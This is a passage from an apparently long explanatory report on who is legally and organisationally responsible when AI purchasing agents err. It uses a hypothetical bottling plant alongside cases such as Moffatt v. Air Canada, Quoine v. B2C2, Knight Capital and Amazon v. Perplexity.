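A human buyer can bind the company in two ways. *Actual authority* covers what the company has told the buyer to do, as the buyer reasonably understands it. The buyer here has no actual authority above $5,000. *Apparent authority* exists when something the company did leads the supplier to reasonably believe that the buyer may place the order. If the plant gave the buyer the title of purchasing manager and has paid for similar orders before, the supplier can probably hold the plant to the full $20,000, and the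 secret limit matters only between the plant and its buyer.

If the supplier knew about the limit, it could not reasonably have believed that the buyer had authority to place the order, so the order doesn't bind the plant. But if a manager learns what happened and keeps the parts anyway, the plant has ratified the order, or approved it after the fact, and is bound by it. The plant generally can't ratify only part of the order, such as the first $5,000.

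With an AI agent, the supplier can skip the question of authority and argue that the order was the plant's own act. The results are mostly the same:

| Situation | Human buyer | AI agent treated as a tool |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier doesn't know the limit, and the plant has paid for similar orders | Binds the plant | Binds the plant |
| The supplier doesn't know the limit, and nothing the plant did suggests that this buyer may order such goods | Probably doesn't bind the plant | Probably binds the plant |
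| The supplier knows the limit | Doesn't bind the plant | Probably doesn't bind the plant |
| The plant learns of the order and keeps the parts | Binds the plant | Binds the plant |

The two approaches differ in the second row. If a maintenance technician phoned an unfamiliar dealer and ordered a forklift, the dealer would have little reason to think that a technician had the authority to do so. If the same order arrives from the plant's purchasing system, the dealer sees only that the plant has ordered a forklift.

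In the third row, the supplier can't reasonably read a $20,000 order as the plant's agreement when it knows that the plant permits orders of only up to $5,000. The plant might also get out of the deal on the ground of mistake, which the next section covers.

A company should therefore tell suppliers its agent's limit, for example in the supply contract or a signed mandate. But a supplier that knows only the $5,000 per-order limit may have no reason to question four orders of $5,000, so the plant should disclose its monthly limit as well. Disclosure does carry the risk, mentioned earlier, that suppliers will quote just below the limit.

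### Should agency law apply anyway?

In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued that the law could treat a capable program as an agent for making contracts without giving it full legal personality. The company would then be bound by contracts the program made within its actual or apparent authority. Supporters of this approach point out that in Roman law enslaved people had no legal personality but could make some contracts that bound their owners.

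Applying agency law is appealing because it limits liability in a familiar way. If every output is the company's own act, the company is responsible for even a bizarre order unless it can find an exception. Under agency law, the first question would be whether the supplier had good reason to think the order was authorized.

Contract law already judges agreement by outward statements. For that reason, Eliza Mik's *From Automation to Autonomy* (2020) argues that greater autonomy doesn't create a gap in the law and that a computer remains a tool. Actual authority is also awkward to apply to software, because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed the principal wanted.

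There is also a practical objection, which is that the supplier may have no one to sue. When a human buyer exceeds their authority and the company escapes the contract, the supplier can usually sue the buyer for claiming authority they lacked. It can't sue an AI agent, so it bears the loss unless another legal person is at fault, even though the plant chose the agent and could have limited it.

For ordinary trade between companies, this objection seems strong enough to favour treating the AI agent as a tool. The law can still consider what the supplier had reason to believe, which is the most useful part of agency law, without calling the software an agent. UNCITRAL's optional article comes close to this approach. UNCITRAL also says that its attribution rule isn't meant to displace agency law, which still applies to people and companies that use the system on someone else's behalf.

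Blycha and colleagues worry more about proof than about legal doctrine. Current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not which company is legally responsible for the agent or whether that company validly granted the agent's authority. This matters most when agents from several firms work together. If the plant's agent asks another firm's sourcing agent to find bearings, and that agent places the order, the supplier may not know which firm is its customer. The paper proposes a register that ties every agent to an identified legal person, and lists testing the idea in practice among its open questions. Two firms that trade regularly can solve most of the problem by naming the customer in their contract.

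### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death in November 2022. According to the airline's chatbot, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days after their ticket was issued. Under the actual policy, which was on another page of the airline's website, customers couldn't get the reduction after they had travelled. Air Canada refused to refund Moffatt the difference in fare.

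Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees.

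The decision doesn't bind other courts. Moffatt won because the airline had negligently given wrong information, and the damages covered the loss from relying on it, so the case doesn't establish that a chatbot can make a contract. Unlike the statements of Air Canada's chatbot, a promise from an agent with authority to issue refunds could itself be an agreement. Still, the tribunal's rejection of the separate-entity argument is likely to persuade other judges, since it matches the statutes and the older cases about machines.

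Since then, courts do not seem to have ruled as clearly on a contract made by a language-model agent. The most prominent 2026 decision about shopping agents, *Amazon v. Perplexity*, dealt with whether such an agent could access a website, not whether its purchases were binding.

### A supplier's website can still refuse the agent

Even when a company authorizes its agent to buy, it can't give the agent a right to use someone else's website. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a web browser with an assistant that can shop for users. Amazon had tried to block the assistant and demanded that Perplexity stop.

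In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser, a temporary order while the case continues. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon" (Engadget, *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*). On this reasoning, an agent needs permission from both the customer and the website. An appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

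On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the injunction aside. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the court held that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the website under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, but the court left its decision in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case goes back to the lower court.

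The ruling fits well with attribution, because if the user enters the shop through the tool, it is natural to say that the user also makes the purchase. But the court was interpreting the word "access" in a computer crime law. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software industry group supporting Amazon complained that the decision leaves unclear when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does.

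The facts of the case may also limit how far the ruling helps companies. Comet's assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and gets back instructions for navigating the site. According to the opinion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" because it relies on direction from the user. That description fits less well for a purchasing agent that runs on a server all night and decides for itself when to order.

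The ruling also doesn't require Amazon to serve agents. Even if a website can't sue under a hacking law, it can still try to block automated visitors, close accounts or enforce its terms of use. Distribution Strategy Group's *Amazon Business Deploys AI Across Procurement* describes Amazon's own "Buy for Me" agent, which completes purchases on other merchants' websites, so Amazon isn't opposed to shopping agents in general.

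The bottling plant buys from only six suppliers, so it can ask each of them for permission. The agreement granting that permission could also name the account the agent will use, state the agent's limits, and provide that an order above those limits doesn't bind the plant until a named person confirms it.

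## Who bears the loss when an automated purchase or price is wrong?

The company that uses the agent usually bears most of the loss. It can sometimes return a mistaken order to the supplier. But AI providers cap their liability far below the likely loss, card rules mostly treat the agent's purchase as the cardholder's own, and most business insurance predates errors of this kind.

Suppose the bottling plant needs 100 seal kits at $40 each. The supplier packs the kits in boxes of 100, and the agent orders 100 boxes by mistake. The plant's policy check multiplies 100 by $40, gets $4,000 and approves the order. The supplier's system counts 10,000 kits and bills $400,000, which is $396,000 more than the plant meant to spend.

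How much of the $396,000 the plant loses depends on whether it can return, resell or cancel the extra kits. If the supplier takes them back for a 15% fee, the plant loses $59,400. If the plant has to sell them elsewhere at half price, it loses $198,000. If it cancels before the supplier ships, the law generally lets the supplier recover only what the cancellation cost it, such as $99,000 in lost profit on a 25% margin. The plant loses the whole amount only if it has to pay for the kits and nobody else wants them.

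### Handing the mistake back to the supplier

Courts rarely release a company from a contract because of a unilateral mistake, meaning one that only one side made, since the other side was entitled to rely on the order. They are more willing to do so if the other side knew of the mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant per piece. The English court released them because a buyer who knew the trade couldn't reasonably have believed the offer. The plant's confusion of boxes with single kits is much the same error.

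American courts often follow section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which lets one side void a contract over its own mistake if certain conditions are met. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) applies this rule to AI agents' purchasing errors. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the deal and materially affect it, and the mistaken side must not have taken on the risk. It must also be true either that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the other side caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. A supplier that has sold a plant 100 kits at a time for years has reason to question an order for 10,000, but a new supplier may not.

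Who bears the loss also depends on the cause of the error. An agent might order 10,000 kits because a faulty stock count shows that the plant needs them. The order is what the agent intended, but the reason for it is wrong. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English court enforced a settlement even though one side had used the wrong unloading date for a ship to calculate the amount, and the other side had noticed and kept quiet. American law is somewhat more flexible, because a basic assumption can concern the facts behind a deal.

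### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal

If a supplier's software accepts a mistaken order, nobody at the supplier knows about the mistake at that moment. The leading case on this problem is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed about 98% of the standing offers on it. In April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those offers, so the program stopped making new ones. Six days later, few offers were left. The exchange's software then flagged two customers trading with borrowed ether as at risk of being unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

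The cheapest remaining offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software used a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had too little market data. That was roughly 250 times the market price of about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, the customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

The court asked whether Maxime Boonen, the B2C2 director who wrote almost all of its trading software, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept the preset price. It also asked whether he had programmed the software to take advantage of this. It considered what he knew from the time of programming until the trades, because otherwise a firm could discover an error that its software was about to exploit and leave the software running.

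Four of the five judges let the trades stand. Boonen had chosen the preset price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 from unexpected events. He had already lowered it twice, most recently from 50 bitcoin to 10. The majority also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, but hadn't been mistaken about the terms of the trades. The software on both sides had traded as programmed.

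Quoine's contract weakened its position by describing a completed order as irreversible. A separate risk statement on its website warned that Quoine might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court held that Quoine hadn't given users enough notice to make this part of the contract. A company that wants a right to cancel absurd orders therefore needs to put it in the agreement that the other side accepts.

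The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, called computers "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2 emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", so it recognised the error as soon as a person looked. Quoine could also have reversed the trades without harming anyone else.

In the seal kit example, the two approaches could produce opposite results:

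| When a person at the supplier notices | Majority's approach | Mance's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Before the supplier accepts the order | The plant can argue mistake | The plant can argue mistake |
| An hour after the software accepts it, before shipping | The plant probably has to pay | The plant can probably cancel |
| After the supplier has bought special materials for the kits | The plant probably has to pay | The plant's case is much weaker |

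The majority's approach gives suppliers little reason to have anyone read unusual orders, because a supplier that reads the plant's order before accepting it may lose a $400,000 sale that it could keep by leaving everything to software. Mance's approach therefore seems better for ordinary goods, since a supplier can often return unshipped kits to stock. On an exchange, traders may resell within seconds, so certainty matters more. Mance allowed for this by making relief depend on whether anyone else had acquired an interest in the bitcoin.

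It is unclear how far the majority's reasoning applies to AI agents. The court stressed that both programs were deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. A language model is less predictable, and the people who trained it probably know nothing about the goods it buys, such as seal kits. The court also mentioned the knowledge of the person running the algorithm. For an AI agent, it makes more sense to consider that person's knowledge than the programmer's.

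The plant and its supplier can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing on a way to check orders. For example, they could require the supplier's system to send back the number of single kits and the total price before accepting an order. Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, if two firms agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that firm can undo an error the other would have caught by following it. The same section lets individuals undo some errors they make when dealing with a company's software, but it doesn't give a company the same right when its own agent makes the error.

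### Cancelled and honoured prices

If the plant's pricing agent lists a $24 case of drinks at $2.40, a customer who orders it is in the same position as the supplier. Many online shops' terms treat an order as an offer that the shop accepts only when it ships the goods. If the plant's terms do the same, the plant can generally cancel any orders it hasn't shipped.

For goods already on their way, the plant would have to rely on the legal doctrine of mistake. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), Singapore's highest court released a shop from contracts to sell printers worth 3,854 Singapore dollars for 66 each. The six buyers who sued had ordered more than 1,600 printers and knew the price was wrong. The plant's case would be harder because a buyer could believe $2.40 was a clearance price. But someone who ordered 300 cases after reading online about a pricing error would have a weak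 claim to them.

In practice, who bears the loss often depends on how quickly the warehouse ships the orders. On the evening of December 12, 2014, a fault in the repricing tool RepricerExpress cut many prices on Amazon's UK site to one penny for about an hour. Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* reported more than 2,000 affected sellers. Amazon told reporters that it had quickly cancelled most of the orders. But it couldn't cancel those it had already dispatched and charged to customers, according to Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014).

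Sellers bore the loss on goods that had already shipped. Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014) reported that the owner of the video games shop Go2Games had shipped stock worth £10,990.78. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* quotes another seller who claimed to have lost £100,000 of stock within two hours. Amazon also kept its fee, so sellers owed more on each sale than they received (Van Looveren, *Software error sparked exceptional Amazon sales*, 2014).

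RepricerExpress had advertised its service as "risk free and safe in every way". Its chief executive apologised, but it wasn't clear at the time whether sellers would get any compensation. Customers whose orders Amazon cancelled missed out on a bargain but lost nothing else.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock exchanges have fixed rules about which mistaken trades they can cancel. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on trades it didn't want, and it had to keep most of them.

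*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces Knight's faulty trades to a technician who failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held an old program that no longer kept track of how many shares it had already traded. When 212 customer orders reached that server, the program sent out millions of orders and completed over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

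The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. Under rules American exchanges adopted after the "flash crash" of May 2010, they could cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price when an event affected this many stocks. Knight's trading moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, but few moved by 30%. The SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, said the clear rules had given the market certainty, according to CMS's *SEC* (2012).

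The firms on the other side of most trades had no reason to suspect a mistake, because the prices looked ordinary. This is why the rules concentrate on stopping bad orders in advance. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires brokers with direct access to a market to have controls that reject three kinds of order:

- orders that take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit
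- orders outside suitable price or size limits, either singly or over a short period
- orders that appear to be duplicates.

Knight broke this rule, and the SEC fined it $12 million on top of its loss (Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013)). Some of the missing checks would have been easy to add. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The account that accumulated the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them.

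The rule hasn't completely solved the problem. FINRA, which supervises American brokers, lists firms' continuing failures in its *Market Access Rule* guidance, including exempting some types of order from price checks and setting unreasonable capital limits.

The rule doesn't cover a bottling plant, but the plant could copy the rule's size limit. If the plant's largest previous order was for 300 kits, it could have set the limit at 1,000. A check that converted boxes to single kits before applying that limit would have blocked the order.

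### What AI providers' contracts cover

If the agent misread the box size, the contract will usually prevent the plant from recovering its loss from the AI provider. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic all disclaim any warranty that their models' output is accurate, according to the trade publication Reworked. They also exclude consequential losses (those that follow indirectly from a failure) and typically cap damages at the previous 12 months' fees.

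Suppose the plant pays $2,000 a month for its agent. A cap of 12 months' fees would be $24,000, or about 6% of the $396,000. To recover even that, the plant would have to prove that the provider broke the contract, which is difficult when the provider never promised accuracy.

Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) points out that software contracts usually exclude the losses a faulty agent is likely to cause, such as lost profits from a mispriced product, lost data and regulatory fines. The plant might argue that the money it spent on unwanted kits is a direct loss, but it would have a harder time recovering the profit it lost on drinks sold at $2.40.

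Some contracts go further and make the customer responsible for everything the agent does. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes terms from the bank Chase under which whoever deploys an agent is responsible for its errors, even if the agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". The software company Docker disclaims liability for agents' actions, whether or not they were authorized or foreseeable, and its customers must also defend it against third-party claims.

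Some AI providers offer an indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal claims, but it usually covers copyright claims, not bad purchases. Microsoft, for example, covers copyright claims over Copilot's output if the customer used its built-in safeguards (何, 2026, *AI 代理人數據侵權風險轉嫁用戶 新創簽約須關注賠償條款*). Many other providers limit even this protection to infringements they knew about, and a customer can hardly ever prove that the provider knew.

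Providers have a good reason to cap what they owe. If a faulty update caused the same $396,000 error at 1,000 customers, the provider would face claims of $396 million.

Large customers may negotiate better terms. Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) reports that sophisticated buyers are pressing for performance warranties and audit rights. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026) suggests having the provider run the agent and sell its work as a service, so that the contract covers whether the job was done properly. The same firm says most agents still come with ordinary software terms, so few companies have this protection yet. A plant with less bargaining power could at least ask the provider to treat the cost of unintended purchases as a direct loss and to set the liability cap at several years' fees.

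### The EU's new product liability rules

EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive into national law. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, and it expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Even so, it does almost nothing for the plant.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used only for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. It also doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as the money spent on 9,900 unwanted kits. The plant therefore has to rely on its contract with the provider or on national law.

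The directive could even add to the plant's costs. If the agent bought seals that weren't safe for food and a customer fell ill, the customer could claim against the plant as the drink's manufacturer.

### Disputing a card payment

A supplier would probably send an invoice for $400,000 and expect a bank transfer, so card rules wouldn't apply. Card rules matter more for the smaller purchases that agents make online.

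A cardholder who disputes a payment asks the card issuer for a chargeback, which takes the money back from the seller. The usual grounds include fraud, goods that never arrived, and goods that don't match their description. None of these applies to the seal kits, because the supplier delivered what the agent ordered. US law also limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use, but the plant would struggle to argue that the purchase was unauthorized, because it gave the agent the card.

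Visa has begun to write rules for purchases by AI agents. As of April 2026, they require identity verification and a payment token issued for the agent, according to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* adds that the cardholder must define the payment instructions and acknowledge responsibility. TinyFish interprets this as making cardholders responsible for payments their agents initiate.

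Mastercard's public processing rules don't mention agents, so the law firm FBT Gibbons thinks existing rules on stored cards and disputes have to determine who bears the loss. In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which links a customer's identity, instructions and purchase in one tamper-resistant record (PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*). The record could show that a plant asked for 100 kits and the agent ordered 10,000, but it doesn't determine who pays for the extra 9,900.

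Neither network's public guides include a dispute category for agent errors. Chargebacks911, a company that handles disputes for sellers, argues that the current system assumes a person decided to buy (The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*). The company has a commercial interest in the problem, but the seal kit case supports its point.

In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express has promised to protect eligible customers from charges caused by an agent's error. The customer must have authorized a registered agent, and the agent must have sent American Express the customer's authenticated intent. Payments Dive reports that the company presented this as a first among its peers. The value of the protection will depend on its terms, such as whether it covers business cards and how much it pays. It may not help if the agent enters the wrong quantity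 in the record of the customer's intent.

A successful chargeback moves the loss to the supplier, but the supplier can still sue the plant for the price if the contract is valid.

### Exclusions and new insurance policies

Business insurance comes in separate policies, and an agent's buying error can fall outside all of them. General liability insurance pays when the company injures someone or damages their property. Crime insurance covers theft and fraud, and cyber insurance mainly covers attacks and data breaches. If a fraudster tricked the agent into ordering the kits, one of these policies might pay. If the agent only confused boxes with single kits, the error is closer to a bad business decision, which insurers generally don't cover.

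Many older insurance policies don't mention AI, which leaves insurers and policyholders to argue about what is covered. Rosanes (2026) warns in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that such disputes may already be forming. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies since January 2026. W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional errors.

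Other insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London for AI tools that perform worse than expected. Such a policy suits an agent whose error rate rises from 2% to 10%. It might not pay for one very expensive error by an agent that is otherwise as accurate as promised, so the plant would have to ask for cover on single transactions.

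The premium needn't be high if such errors are rare. If the plant has a 0.2% chance each year of losing $396,000, its expected loss is $792 a year. An insurer that needs 40% of its premiums for expenses and profit would charge about $1,320. But insurers have little claims history for estimating that 0.2%, and one faulty model could produce many claims at once, so a real insurer would probably charge more. It would also want to see how the plant checks its orders first.

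### Placing the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to do so. The seal kit order is a useful test because several parties could have stopped it:

| Who | Precaution | Invented cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plant | Convert boxes to single kits and compare the quantity with past orders | $100 a year |
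| Supplier | Phone the customer about any order over ten times the usual size | $10 a call |
| AI provider | Make the agent confirm the pack size before ordering | $200,000 once, for all customers |
| Card issuer | Decline charges above a cap set by the plant | Almost nothing |

If the plant's check prevents 95% of these errors, it saves about $750 a year at a cost of $100. This supports leaving the loss with the plant, which knows how many kits it needs and chose to let an agent order them. The case is even clearer for Knight Capital, which could have enforced its own $2 million limit, while the firms that traded with it had no way to spot the error.

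But the supplier's $10 phone call is also worth making, because it prevents an average loss of $396 per call even if only one unusually large order in a thousand is a mistake. If the plant always had to pay, the supplier would have no reason to call. The American rule on mistake gives both sides a reason to be careful, because the loss starts with the plant and moves to the supplier only if the supplier had reason to know of the mistake. The Singapore majority's approach does this less well when software accepts the order.

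Current contracts with AI providers are harder to defend on these grounds. If 5,000 customers each face an expected loss of $792 a year from the pack-size error, together they lose almost $4 million a year, and the provider could prevent much of that for $200,000. Under the usual terms, doing so would save the provider little in damages. It might still fix the problem to keep its customers, but they may not learn how common the error is until they have lost money to it. The same problem arose with the penny sales on Amazon, where one fix by RepricerExpress could have protected more than 2,000 sellers.

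A better contract would leave the plant responsible for errors caused by its own data and settings, and have the provider share the cost of faults in the agent. If the provider paid for everything, the plant would have less reason to check its orders. If the plant paid the first $50,000 of a loss caused by a fault in the agent and half of the rest, it would bear $223,000 of the $396,000 and the provider $173,000. The plant would then still have good reason to spend $100 a year on the quantity check.

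## Who answers inside the company for a decision nobody approved?

A company can name in advance the person who must explain what an agent did and correct it, but it can't decide who deserves blame until afterward, because that depends on what people knew and what they could have done. Who pays is a separate question that depends mostly on contracts and insurance.

### Bearings from a firm that vanished

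Suppose a buyer in the bottling plant's purchasing department checks a new firm's registration and bank account, then adds it to the agent's list of approved suppliers. Starting on March 2, the agent orders $4,500 worth of bearings from the firm every five weeks. The other suppliers charge $7,500 for the same bearings. Each order is under the $5,000 limit, and the orders are too far apart for the plant's 30-day rule to add them together. The plant flags prices well above the last one paid, but not prices that are suspiciously low.

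When the second delivery arrives in April, the receiving clerk types "packaging looks different" into a comments box that nobody reads. In July an engineer finds that the bearings are counterfeit. Nobody approved any of the four orders, and the supplier has disappeared with $18,000.

Someone now has to find out how this happened, replace the bearings and change the rules. This duty comes with the job, so a maintenance manager who started in June must still explain the orders from March. The new manager deserves no blame for those orders, because blame depends on a person's own conduct.

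| Person | What they must explain or correct | When they would deserve blame |
|---|---|---|
| Plant director, who granted the authority | Why the agent could buy from any listed firm without approval | The director knew that purchasing barely checked new firms |
| Maintenance manager, the agent's named owner | What the agent bought, and which pumps contain counterfeit parts | The manager skipped the regular reviews of its orders |
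| Engineers who configured the agent and its checks | Why no rule flagged a low price | Someone had asked for such a rule and they left it out |
| Receiving clerk, the last person who could have intervened | What the clerk saw in April | The clerk recognized the fakes and kept quiet |
| Chief executive and chief financial officer | Whether the company had a sound way to approve suppliers | They knew of earlier frauds and changed nothing |
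| Buyer who listed the firm | How the firm got onto the list | The buyer skipped a required check |

The buyer is easy to overlook because they never touched the agent. The named owner should lead the explanation, since someone has to collect the facts from the other five. If nothing in the right-hand column happened, perhaps nobody deserves blame, because fraudsters sometimes deceive careful people, as they did long before companies had agents.

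### Is there a responsibility gap?

Blame is harder to assign when the agent makes a mistake for which the company would have blamed a human buyer. A price 40% below everyone else's should make an experienced buyer suspicious, but the agent treated it as a bargain. Blaming the agent achieves nothing, so the company has to decide whether to blame a person instead.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be held responsible for what a machine does. On his account, people are responsible only if they have enough control over the machine, which requires being able to predict its behavior. A machine that learns may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is fairly responsible.

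Critics reply that people chose to use the machine. Sven Nyholm, in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018), argues that such systems act under human supervision and authority, so responsibility generally lies with the people who direct them. Deborah Johnson argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people decide how to design these systems and who must answer for them. The plant director only needed to know that agents can be fooled, not to predict this particular purchase, just as someone who lets an untrained dog off its lead needn't predict whom it will bite. Blycha and colleagues point out that the legal test is also whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen.

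This reply is convincing about the duty to explain and correct, but less so about blame. Suppose the director had first tested the agent on 500 fake suppliers, and it had rejected 490 of them. Letting it buy cheap parts might then have been a reasonable risk, even though some fraud would eventually get through. The director would still have to answer for delegating, but it would be unfair to treat them as if they had personally ignored the suspicious price.

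So Matthias is probably right that sometimes no one is to blame. A company can still make sure that someone always has to explain the damage and repair it.

### Blaming the nearest person

A company under pressure to blame someone may pick whoever was closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, whereas this person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its speed sensors iced over and its autopilot disconnected. Blame centered on the pilots, although automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

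At the plant, the receiving clerk is the obvious candidate to answer for the decision, because the clerk handled the counterfeit parts and signed for them. But the clerk had no authority to stop the agent, and reported the odd packaging in the only place available.

A named owner can end up in the same position. If a manager owns 60 agents and has two hours a week to supervise them, each agent gets two minutes. The company can punish that manager when something goes wrong, but the agents still get little supervision. COSO wants owners to have the authority to make necessary changes as well as accountability for the results. In practice, an owner should be able to read the agent's records, stop the agent without asking anyone, and refuse any new agent or wider limit they can't supervise.

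If Matthias is right, the company shouldn't promise that an agent's owner will take the blame for everything the agent does. His critics' argument implies that whoever decided to delegate to the agent must stay answerable after naming an owner. Elish's work suggests that before disciplining the owner, the company should check what they could have done.

### What executives certify under Sarbanes-Oxley

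If the plant belongs to a company listed in the United States, the chief executive and chief financial officer already answer for the system that let these orders through. Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (2002) requires them to certify in each quarterly and annual report that they are responsible for the company's internal controls. Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and at larger companies an outside auditor must also give an opinion on them.

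The Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of these controls includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorized. The definition doesn't require a person to approve each purchase, but the company should be able to show who authorized the agent's limit, what the limit was on the day of an order, and whether the checks enforced it.

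An $18,000 loss is far too small to distort a large company's accounts, but auditors judge a weakness by the misstatement it could allow, not just by what has already happened. If the company runs 200 agents under the same rules, each with $25,000 a month to spend, poor supplier checks could affect up to $60 million of purchases a year.

In 2018 the Commission reported that nine listed companies had lost nearly $100 million to this kind of fraud, through emails from fake executives and suppliers. It brought no charges but told companies to consider such frauds when designing their accounting controls.

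COSO's 2026 guidance helps determine how much evidence an auditor will want. Under its working definition, management relies on AI when the AI's output is part of the evidence that a financial reporting control works. If a manager approves an entry using only the AI's match between the entry and its supporting documents, the company is relying on the AI and has to keep the prompt, configuration and model version, justify its sampling and show how it resolved exceptions. If a person redoes the match on a sample of entries, the company isn't relying on the AI and may need less evidence. The stricter standard should therefore apply to an agent that matches and pays invoices with no person involved.

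Companies have some freedom in how they apply the guidance, because it isn't law and KPMG (2026) distinguishes it from COSO's formal frameworks, which set authoritative expectations. The accounting firm EY reads the guidance as requiring evidence of how AI shaped a judgment, as well as checks on the final output. Many companies probably aren't ready for this. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, says only 21% of organizations have a mature governance model for autonomous agents.

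### An agent that orders and approves

Suppose the plant also lets the agent vet suppliers. A fraudster sends it a forged quality certificate and a low quote. The agent adds the fraudster's firm to the approved list, requests the bearings, approves its own request because the firm is on the list, and later releases the payment. The paperwork shows a complete set of approvals, but they all depend on the agent's one judgment that the supplier was legitimate.

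This breaks segregation of duties because the fraudster has to deceive only the agent. If the certificate fools the agent 20% of the time, the fraud succeeds 20% of the time. If an independent buyer also has to accept the firm and is fooled just as often, the fraud succeeds only 4% of the time.

The plant's original arrangement is easier to defend, even though nobody approves orders under $5,000. Purchasing controls the supplier list, separate software checks each order, and a clerk receives the goods. As long as the agent can't change the list or the rules, managers have in effect approved a class of orders in advance, and they remain answerable for how they defined that class.

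A shared login can undo this separation without anyone noticing. If the agent uses the maintenance supervisor's account, the log will list the supervisor as the approver of orders they never saw. An auditor then can't tell whether the agent approved its own requests, and the supervisor can't prove they weren't involved.

### What the board has to know

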